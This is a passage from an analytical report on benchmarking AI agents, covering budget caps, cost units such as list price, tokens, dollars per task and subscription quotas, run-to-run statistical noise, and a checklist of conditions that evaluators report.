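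*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs of security agents and checks which would still have succeeded under a lower limit. Because each comparison uses the same run, chance differences between two attempts can't affect it. On Cybench, a set of exercises in finding security flaws, success rose with the amount the agent could spend. On BOTS, where the agent investigates attacks after they have happened, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some runs that scored lower, and more spending brought no meaningful improvement.

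Outsiders can seldom tell from published scores whether limits cut some models off sooner than others. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no cap on turns.

### When a budget is large enough

McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at the last doubling of the budget. They calculate

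g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase if it kept improving at the same rate. They treat a curve as nearly flat if g is below one point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points.

That standard is strict for the number of runs available. Each Terminal-Bench curve comes from 430 runs, so two late successes put a model above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs per curve, one is enough. A g above the threshold may therefore mean that the budget is too small, or only that a run or two were lucky. Even if g is below the threshold, the budget could be too small for a few hard tasks that no model has solved yet, or another limit, such as a cap on turns, could be keeping the curve flat.

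A flat curve is therefore more convincing when few runs ended at any limit. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5's completion rate and partial score are the same at 300 steps as at 500, and a limit held back only one of its runs. Opus 4.7 still gained from going beyond 300 steps, though binary completion barely shows it. The next 200 steps added only one completed task but raised its partial score by 9.3 points, and about a quarter of its runs were still short of steps or time at 500. An evaluator would have to raise the cap again to find out what Opus 4.7 could do with single actions. For GPT-5.5, repeating the runs would be a better use of the money.

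## Whether money or quota puts models on an equal footing

Step caps and token budgets stop some agents sooner than others because the agents do different amounts of work per step and per token. Money seems a fairer limit because a dollar is worth the same whichever model it buys, but which of two models is more economical often depends on whether evaluators compare the list price of a token, the number of tokens, the bill, the waiting time or the share of a subscriber's quota.

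### List prices

The price per million tokens is the easiest figure to look up. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this price predicts what a customer pays. For the first version of the study, from March, they ran eight models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They added each model's input and output prices to get a single list price, then compared every pair of models on every set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

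A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one contest problem with written answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. At output prices of $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $3 for Gemini, GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini's about 3.7 cents. Over all nine sets, GPT-5.2 cost $527 and Gemini cost $643, although Gemini's list price was 78% lower.

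Differences in reasoning length caused most of the reversals. When the team recalculated the bills as if reasoning were free, the average number of reversals per set fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

In May, Chen and colleagues published a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, some of them for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32%. The revision adds the number of turns as a second cause, since one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

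The share of reversals depends heavily on which models and settings the team chose. In the March version, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning off, while the other seven models reasoned. By my count from the published costs, comparisons with Haiku account for 25 of the 55 reversals, including the largest, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 come from two pairs of models whose list prices differed by 11% or less. Only 14 of the other 171 comparisons, about 8%, were reversals, but some of those were large. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost more than six times as much as GPT-5.2.

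Moon points out that the study ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, for example, and GPT-5 Mini at medium. The study therefore can't show whether a reversal would hold at a different effort setting, or whether the more expensive model got more answers right.

The cost of running the same model on the same question also varies from run to run. The team ran three of the models six times on each AIME question. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, with GPT-5 Mini.

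### Where a coding agent's tokens go

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that when a model gives a single reply with reasoning switched on, reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost. The costs of coding agents are distributed differently. Bai and colleagues, in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in the same harness on 500 repairs to real code, four times each. They broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs across five phases of its runs, from setup to final cleanup. In every phase, the largest cost was rereading earlier context from the cache, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind.

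The cost of rereading rose steadily during a run. The sudden increases came from turns that added something new, for example by opening a file, running the tests or writing a script.

Some models consistently use more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. This gap doesn't come from some models attempting harder problems, because the models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that none of them solved. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on the tasks nobody solved than on those everybody solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Two models with the same token prices and the same success rate could therefore cost very different amounts to run, depending on how soon each one gives up on tasks it can't solve.

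On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

An agent's own estimate of its token use appears to be a poor basis for setting its budget. When Bai and colleagues asked agents for estimates, the agents systematically underestimated their use. The correlation between estimated and actual tokens never exceeded 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

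### Why tokens are not a common unit

Tokens of different types have very different prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million cached input tokens. At those prices, a run that reads ten million cached tokens and writes 50,000 costs $3, while a run that reads five million and writes 200,000 costs $5. The first run uses nearly twice as many tokens but costs 40% less.

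Tokens also differ between models because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a source file into 10,000 tokens and another's splits it into 13,000. At the same price per token, reading the file with the second model costs 30% more, and under the same token budget that model can read less of the repository. The ratio may also change with the material, since a tokenizer that is efficient for English prose may not be for code or Chinese.

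An evaluator can correct for differences between tokenizers by running all the visible text through one tokenizer, or by counting characters. Neither method works for hidden reasoning if the provider reports only its token count. Token counts are most reliable for comparing the same model version at two effort levels or in two harnesses.

### Dollars per task

Comparing models by cost avoids most of these problems because the cost reflects how long a model reasons, how much it rereads and how its tokenizer splits text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of benchmarks. It prices each type of token separately, divides the total for each benchmark by the number of tasks, and weights the results the same way it weights the scores. The $26.54 per task mentioned earlier for Fable 5.2 is one of these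 averages, from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

That figure depends on caching. Across the whole index, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens and wrote 275 million output tokens. The output costs $11,000 at list price. The input would cost about $226,000 with no caching, but only about $4,500 if every token came from the cache at the 98% discount Artificial Analysis lists. The real cost must be in between, because the model has to read everything once before the server can reuse it. A harness that repeatedly invalidated the cache could therefore make the bill up to 15 times larger without changing anything the agent did. If two models run in different harnesses, part of the difference in their costs may come from how well each harness uses the cache.

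Cost per task also depends on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists Claude Opus 5 at low effort at 43 cents per task on one version of the index, and its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists $1.10 on a later version. At max effort, the model cost Artificial Analysis (2026) $2.03 per task on the July index and $17.79 on the company's separate benchmark of long office projects. The $26.54 for Fable 5.2 comes from a newer version of the index than any used above, so dividing it by an older model's figure would not show how much more expensive Fable is.

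A price change can reverse a ranking even if both models behave exactly as before. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, its regular token prices were 40% below those of Opus 4.8. Yet The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task on the index, while Opus 4.8 cost $1.97. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) explains that at max effort Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns.

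By late July, Artificial Analysis listed Sonnet 5 at $1.53 and Opus 4.8 at $1.80, so Sonnet had gone from 16% more expensive than Opus to 15% cheaper. The likely reason is a discount. Sonnet's June figure of $2.29 used its regular prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but customers were paying introductory prices of $2 and $10, which reduce that figure by a third, to $1.53. Thurrott's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5* says the introductory prices would last through 31 August, but Anthropic still listed them at the end of September. The June ranking therefore used prices that customers weren't paying then or three months later.

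Cutting a model's prices doesn't always make it cheaper to use. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% for Fable 5.1, but the model cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, according to an Artificial Analysis post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). If evaluators publish the number of tokens of each type, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### The cost of Claude Sonnet 5.5

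Two claims about Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says the model costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5. Both models have the same token prices, so the saving has to come from using fewer tokens. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes a post in which Artificial Analysis says Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than any other model it had seen.

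Effort probably explains most of the difference. Artificial Analysis ran Sonnet 5.5 at max effort, where it scored 18 points higher than Sonnet 5. Anthropic's claim is about "most work", and few people do most of their work at max. A model can use fewer tokens than its predecessor on an ordinary job and still use far more at max. Anthropic also said "up to" 30%, so that is the largest saving it found, not the average.

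Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, asked the model at two effort levels to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At xhigh, it produced a good drawing in 41 seconds for 5.74 cents. At max, it reasoned for 128,000 tokens, reached its limit and returned no drawing, at a cost of $1.28. This is an anecdote, with one prompt run once at each level, but an evaluator who tested only at max would have recorded a failure at 22 times the price of the xhigh drawing.

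Comparing Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 is harder because Sonnet's input and output prices are half those of Opus, but cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens for both. Cached input is the largest part of many coding agents' bills, and Sonnet has no price advantage on it.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists Opus at $5.98 per task and $8,708 for the whole index. Its 260 million output tokens account for $5,200 of that, and input for about $3,500. If Sonnet used exactly the same tokens, its output would cost $2,600 and its input between 50% and 100% as much as Opus's, depending on how much came from the cache, for a total of about $4,350 to $6,100. Sonnet would therefore start to cost more than Opus somewhere between 1.4 and 2 times as many tokens. Sonnet set the record for output tokens, so it may well have cost more at max effort.

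A buyer who chose Sonnet 5.5 at max effort to save money could have paid more than for Opus 5.5 and received a score two points lower. The same buyer might save a good deal at medium effort. Whether Sonnet is cheaper than Opus depends on the effort setting and the kind of work.

### Waiting time

At max effort, Fable 5.2 takes more than three times as long per task as the median for comparable models, which is 12.9 minutes. These figures measure inference time, the time the model spends computing, so they presumably exclude slow test suites and downloads. The difference matters much more to someone waiting for the result than to someone who will read it the next morning.

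Customers can also pay for a fast mode, which generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the token price, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. If it sped up the whole task by that much, Fable 5.2 would finish in about 18 minutes for about $53. A ranking by time alone would favor whoever paid for the fast mode. The provider's servers also affect how long a task takes, which Sun and colleagues allowed for in their time limits. For both reasons, time is best reported in a second column beside cost.

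### Subscription quotas

Subscribers pay a fixed fee instead of paying by the token, so using a model leaves them less quota for other work that day or week. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are both good everyday choices for anyone who can stay within their quota with either. This is one user's opinion, but his condition is about quota, and he doesn't mention Fable's token prices, which are twice those of Opus.

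Subscriptions work for chat because a typical user consumes a predictable, limited number of tokens. Bai and colleagues point out that this does not hold for agents, which can use a great many tokens even on a simple problem. A provider that sells agents for a fixed fee therefore has a strong reason to limit their use.

A quota can combine a short limit, covering five hours for example, which restricts how quickly a subscriber can work, with a weekly limit, which restricts the total. If the weekly allowance equals ten full five-hour allowances, an agent working nonstop at the five-hour limit would use it up in 50 hours and then wait 118 hours for the next week. The short limit may renew all at once or gradually as earlier use expires, which affects how soon a stopped run can continue.

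The share of quota that a run uses depends on its effort setting and on the size of the allowance, which the provider can change. The effect of effort on quota was one of Anthropic's reasons for lowering Claude Code's default effort in the spring. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the limits for its Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers when it released Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Pushes Sonnet 5.5 With Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% Lower Cost* (Reed, 2026) reports that the increase applied to the five-hour limits.

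Changing the model and the allowance together makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. Anthropic says that typical work costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Suppose a task used 10% of the five-hour allowance with Opus 5, the new model uses 40% less, and the allowance has grown by a quarter. The task now uses 4.8% of the allowance. A tester who looked only at the percentages would credit the model with a 52% saving, although part of it came from the larger allowance. A subscriber who usually reaches a weekly limit first might not notice the larger five-hour allowance.

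### How a quota distorts a test

Suppose a tester runs two agents on 50 tasks, three times each, for 150 runs per agent. Each run uses 5% of a five-hour window's quota for one agent and 10% for the other. The first agent can finish 20 runs per window and needs eight windows. The second can finish ten and needs 15, so even with no weekly limit, its last batch can't start until 70 hours after its first.

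A tester with only two days has to scale back the test. Running the second agent once per task would reduce its test to five windows, but its score would be noisier than the first agent's. Lowering its effort would fit more runs into each window, but the agents would no longer both run at the settings the tester chose. Either change affects only the agent that uses more quota, and a results table may not mention it.

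The quota also interrupts long runs more often than short ones. If a run starts at a random point in the allowance, its chance of being interrupted is about equal to the share of the allowance it needs, so a run that needs 2% has about a 2% chance and one that needs 20% has about a 20% chance. A tester who counts interrupted runs as failures penalises the agent for the subscription plan's limit. Dropping those runs is no better, because it removes mostly long tasks, which are often the hard ones.

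Saving the agent's state and resuming after the quota renews is fairer, but the wait can increase usage. Franzen's price list for Claude models shows that customers can store context in the cache for five minutes or an hour. After a wait of several hours, the server has to process the whole context again at the higher rate. If the quota counts this reprocessing, the interrupted run uses more of it than an uninterrupted run would have. The tester can avoid the problem by checking how much quota remains before starting each task.

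Subscribers also don't pay the API price. Someone who pays $100 a month and uses tokens that would cost $400 on the API pays a quarter of the API price, while someone who uses only $20 worth pays five times as much as on the API. The discount can differ between providers even for people who use their full allowance. Suppose model A costs $3 per task on the API and model B costs $2, and each comes with a $20 weekly plan. If A's plan allows 40 tasks and B's allows 20, a task costs 50 cents with A and a dollar with B. A therefore costs 50% more than B on the API but half as much by subscription.

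### Matching the unit to the question

No unit is right for every reader, but each of these questions has a natural one.

| Question | Unit | What the evaluator should publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will give me the lowest API bill? | Dollars per task or per solved task | Effort setting, date, prices, tokens of each type |
| Does a new effort level or harness make this model more economical? | Tokens of each type | Model version, harness, how well caching worked |
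| Which agent will finish first while I wait? | Minutes per task | Speed mode, whether tool time counts |
| Which subscription gets more of my work done? | Tasks solved per week on the plan | Plan, dates, effort setting, interrupted runs |

List price helps answer these questions only after an evaluator has measured how many tokens of each type a model uses on similar work.

Quotas would be much easier to compare if providers stated each allowance in a fixed unit, such as dollars at API prices. They would also need to say how quickly each model uses up the allowance, whether effort changes that rate or only the number of tokens used, and whether cached input counts in full. A dated record of changes to the limits would let readers judge whether an old result still applies. An exact reading of the quota used by each run would let testers check the provider's rules.

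With that information, an evaluator could put subscriptions and API prices on the same chart. Without it, I think evaluators should pay API prices for their main comparison, so that no run stops halfway, and test subscriptions separately as products. They could run the same list of tasks on each plan in the same week and count how many are completed.

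## Whether the differences exceed chance, and what it costs to find out

Adding a second effort setting to a test roughly doubles its cost, and so does repeating every run. Evaluators who test several settings therefore tend to repeat few runs, and a rerun could easily erase two of the differences they report. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level, and Claude Sonnet 5's 6.8-point drop on SWE-Bench Pro from its lowest to its highest setting amounts to three tasks out of 44. Aggarwal and colleagues used 50 OSWorld tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gain from medium to xhigh is a single task.

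### How large a chance difference can be

Suppose an agent has probability p of success on each of n independent runs. One run scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n runs divides the variance by n, so the standard error, the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The variances of two independent measurements add, so the standard error of the difference between settings A and B is

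SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ).

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two results from the Rails experiment, which made 60 runs per setting, fall on either side of it:

| Model and change of effort | Runs solved | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
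|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium to max | 21 to 32 | +18.3 points | 8.9 points | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium to high | 17 to 14 | −5.0 points | 8.0 points | 0.6 |

Chance alone would produce a change at least as large as Gemini's about half the time. Astra's gain just passes the threshold, but the team compared two settings for nine models. Even if effort made no difference to any of them, at least one would change as much as Astra did about 30% of the time. Luna's rise from 0 to 16 solved runs is far too large to be explained by chance, even with nine comparisons.

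An evaluator can also work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

runs per setting. Near a 50% success rate, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,570 independent runs at each setting. At what Astra's Rails runs cost, the two sets would come to about $14,300. With 60 runs per setting, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect this reliably is about 26 points.

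### Why repeats count for less than new tasks

These formulas assume independent runs, but the 60 Rails runs were three attempts at each of 20 tickets. An agent that has failed a ticket twice will probably fail it again, so a third attempt adds less information than a new ticket would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total variance of 1/4 is the sum of 1/12 from differences between tasks and 1/6 from variation between runs of the same task. For 20 tickets run three times each, the simple formula, which treats all 60 runs as independent, gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 5.3 points for a claim about those 20 tickets and 8.3 points for a claim about tickets of that kind in general. Running 60 different tickets once each would reduce the 8.3 points to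 6.5 with the same number of runs.

Real agents' results can vary even less between runs. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. Treating the 250 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Calculating it from the variation among the 50 task averages gives 4.6 points. A single run of each task would have given 4.7 points, so the other 200 runs barely improved the estimate of Astra's ability on such tasks in general.

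Astra needed only about six batches of actions per task there, and results on longer tasks may be less repeatable. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that span several applications, which require more decisions from the agent.

An early decision can determine whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on 500 code-repair tasks, ten times in each of 12 configurations. On one task, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both runs used temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

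Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine passes through the benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, per agent. Those passes would establish an improvement only on the same 500 tasks, because they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench's published error bars because they also omit this variation and cover only variation between runs.

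### Comparing settings task by task

When an agent attempts the same tasks at both settings, an evaluator can subtract one result from the other on each task and average the differences. A task that is hard at medium effort is usually hard at max effort too, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation in difficulty. With m tasks, the standard error of the average difference is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences.

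Astra's totals of 21 and 32 could come from very different results on individual tickets. If eight tickets gained one success, three gained two, three lost one and six stayed the same, the overall gain is 2.6 standard errors. If six tickets went from no successes to three, two went from three to none, one lost a single success and 11 stayed the same, the gain is only 1.3 standard errors. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes the results for each ticket.

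Wang measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score, rather than 1.41 times as large. That halves the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point difference, from 1,570 to about 785. Averaging repeated runs helps further when most of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, eight with pairing, and two to four with pairing and enough repeated runs.

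Existing statistical methods are enough for all of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses decades-old methods to make paired comparisons and adjust for repeated attempts.

### Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores

Reporting the best of several results inflates a score, as the launch tables showed, and the inflation is much larger on small tests. Suppose a model does equally well at all five effort levels, and an evaluator runs each level three times on the 20 tickets in the example based on Miller's case. The highest of the five scores will be about six points too high on average, while a rival with only one effort level will get no such increase.

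The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of tasks and scoring it on another. With 100 tasks, the evaluator might try all five levels on 30, pick the best, and run only that level on the other 70. Luck on the first 30 tasks can lead to the wrong choice, but it can't raise the score on the other 70. METR's staff similarly choose a harness on a development set before the main test.

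Splitting the tasks also saves money, because it takes 220 runs instead of the 500 needed to try every level on every task. The standard error of the final score is about 20% larger, because the score comes from 70 tasks instead of 100. But an evaluator who wants the whole capability curve still has to test every level on the scoring tasks.

### Differences that more runs won't remove

Repeating a test averages out luck but doesn't correct for differences in test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* compares six allowances of memory and processing power, using the same model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit, which ended any task that even briefly exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

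Most of the gain came from the largest allowances. Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly changing the score. Removing the limit raised the score by nearly four more points, because agents could use memory-intensive methods. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory under tight limits. An agent that wrote its own code for the mathematics could have avoided this.

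On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators document and match their conditions. A memory limit could also distort a comparison of effort settings, since agents at higher effort tend to run more tests.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

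Server conditions can also affect results. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though they didn't measure it. An evaluator who runs all the low-effort tasks on Monday and all the high-effort tasks on Tuesday can't tell whether effort or server load caused a difference in scores. Alternating the settings solves this at no extra cost. Some tasks may also fail to run. Epoch AI reports that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

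Results also vary between training runs. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeatedly retrained a desktop agent to correct specific mistakes. Five training runs meant to teach it to click a filter it had overlooked produced success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. An earlier draft of the paper had concluded, after four failed attempts, that this correction couldn't be taught. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with this much variation, a single-run comparison would show a true 7.7-point improvement as a decline 33% to 44% of the time.

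That estimate applies to comparisons between training methods, not to comparisons between two effort settings of one finished model. Sahu and Pandey found almost no variation when they retested the same trained version on fixed screenshots. On whole tasks, however, one configuration succeeded in five out of five runs and then failed in five out of five. They traced this to a server that reloaded the model before each run, and keeping the model loaded made the results stable.

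Faulty grading can hide the effect of effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed the same two of 31 checks at all five effort levels. The researchers found two defects in their own grader. After they fixed these, every level scored 31 out of 31, so the task could not show whether effort helps. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, a ten-point gain on the rest would appear as a seven-point gain on the full benchmark.

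### What a full comparison costs

If an agent costs $72.40 per task, one run through the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800. If the agent completes about half the tasks, its score has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Testing five effort levels at the same average cost would cost about $39,000. Doing this for three such models would cost $117,000, and running all of that five times would cost $586,000. At the $7.39 per task that Aggarwal and colleagues paid for Astra at high effort, one run through 108 tasks would cost about $800.

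Testing agents on a representative subset of tasks can save a lot when the tasks are short. The 50 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected took 15% of the running time of all 295, and estimated the full scores with about half the error of random subsets balanced by difficulty. But on OSWorld 2.0, where each run costs the most, their method kept most of the tasks and so saved little.

Cutting 295 tasks to 50 makes the noise from single runs about 2.4 times as large, so Aggarwal and colleagues' claim that most benchmarks can shrink this way without losing statistical power is too strong for comparisons between close settings. They also chose the OSWorld subset using one configuration of each of nine models, so their checks don't show whether the subset preserves the effect of changing effort.

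An evaluator can stop runs early if they look hopeless, which saves the most when failed runs are long, as one agent's were in the *SWE-Effi* tests. But a stalled run may recover, as GPT-5.5's did in *EdgeBench* when it made its largest advance after four hours.

Ending the whole comparison early is safer if the evaluator sets the stopping rule beforehand. If there is no true difference and the evaluator checks the results five times at equal intervals, stopping when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the chance of a false finding is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check. Raising the threshold to about 2.41 standard errors at every check brings the chance back to 5%, and a large difference can still end the test early.

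Predicting the scores of expensive runs from cheaper ones works best when the runs differ only in their time or token budget and use the same effort setting. *EdgeBench*, for example, accurately forecast average 12-hour scores this way. If the agent can't see its budget, AISI's method of reading the scores at smaller budgets from one long run is even better, because it needs no forecast.

Predicting a model's score at one effort setting from its scores at others is much riskier. On OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 35.3% at low effort to 59.9% at medium. Extrapolating those scores in a straight line gives 84.5% at high effort, but the model scored 60.2%. Kimi K3's gains grew instead, from 3.4 points between low and high effort to 5.9 between high and max. An evaluator who needs the score at the highest effort setting has to run the model at that setting.

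### What a comparison should report

Readers can judge a comparison between agents only if they know the conditions behind each score. The minimum is short:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model requested, and the one that answered if it differed |
| Effort | The level used, even if it was the default, and how the evaluator chose it |
| Harness | Its name, version and tools, and whether the agent could batch actions |
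| Every cap | Limits on steps, tokens, output per turn, time, money and memory |
| Runs cut off | How many runs reached each cap, and how the evaluator scored them |
| Tokens | Uncached input, cached input and output per task |
| Cost | Dollars per task and per solved task, with the prices used |
| Time | Minutes per task, and whether they include tools and waiting |
| Repeats | Runs per task, the result of each one, and the standard error |
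| Date | When the runs took place, and which release of the benchmark they used |

Current leaderboards report some of the items on this list. For OSWorld 2.0, Epoch AI records each run's reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget, estimated cost and both kinds of score. Its description of the data doesn't list tokens, running time, repeats or runs that were cut off. The *Agents on Rails* leaderboard gives effort, token use, cost and speed. The team's posts also report the number of repeats and some of the runs that reached a limit.

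Terminal-Bench's new version numbers help with the last row of the table. When the first number changes, evaluators have to rerun their agents. When the second changes, they only have to regrade old runs, and when the third changes, old scores remain valid. Reports omit caps more often, since most of the sources that AISI's researchers checked left out their limits on tokens, time and turns.
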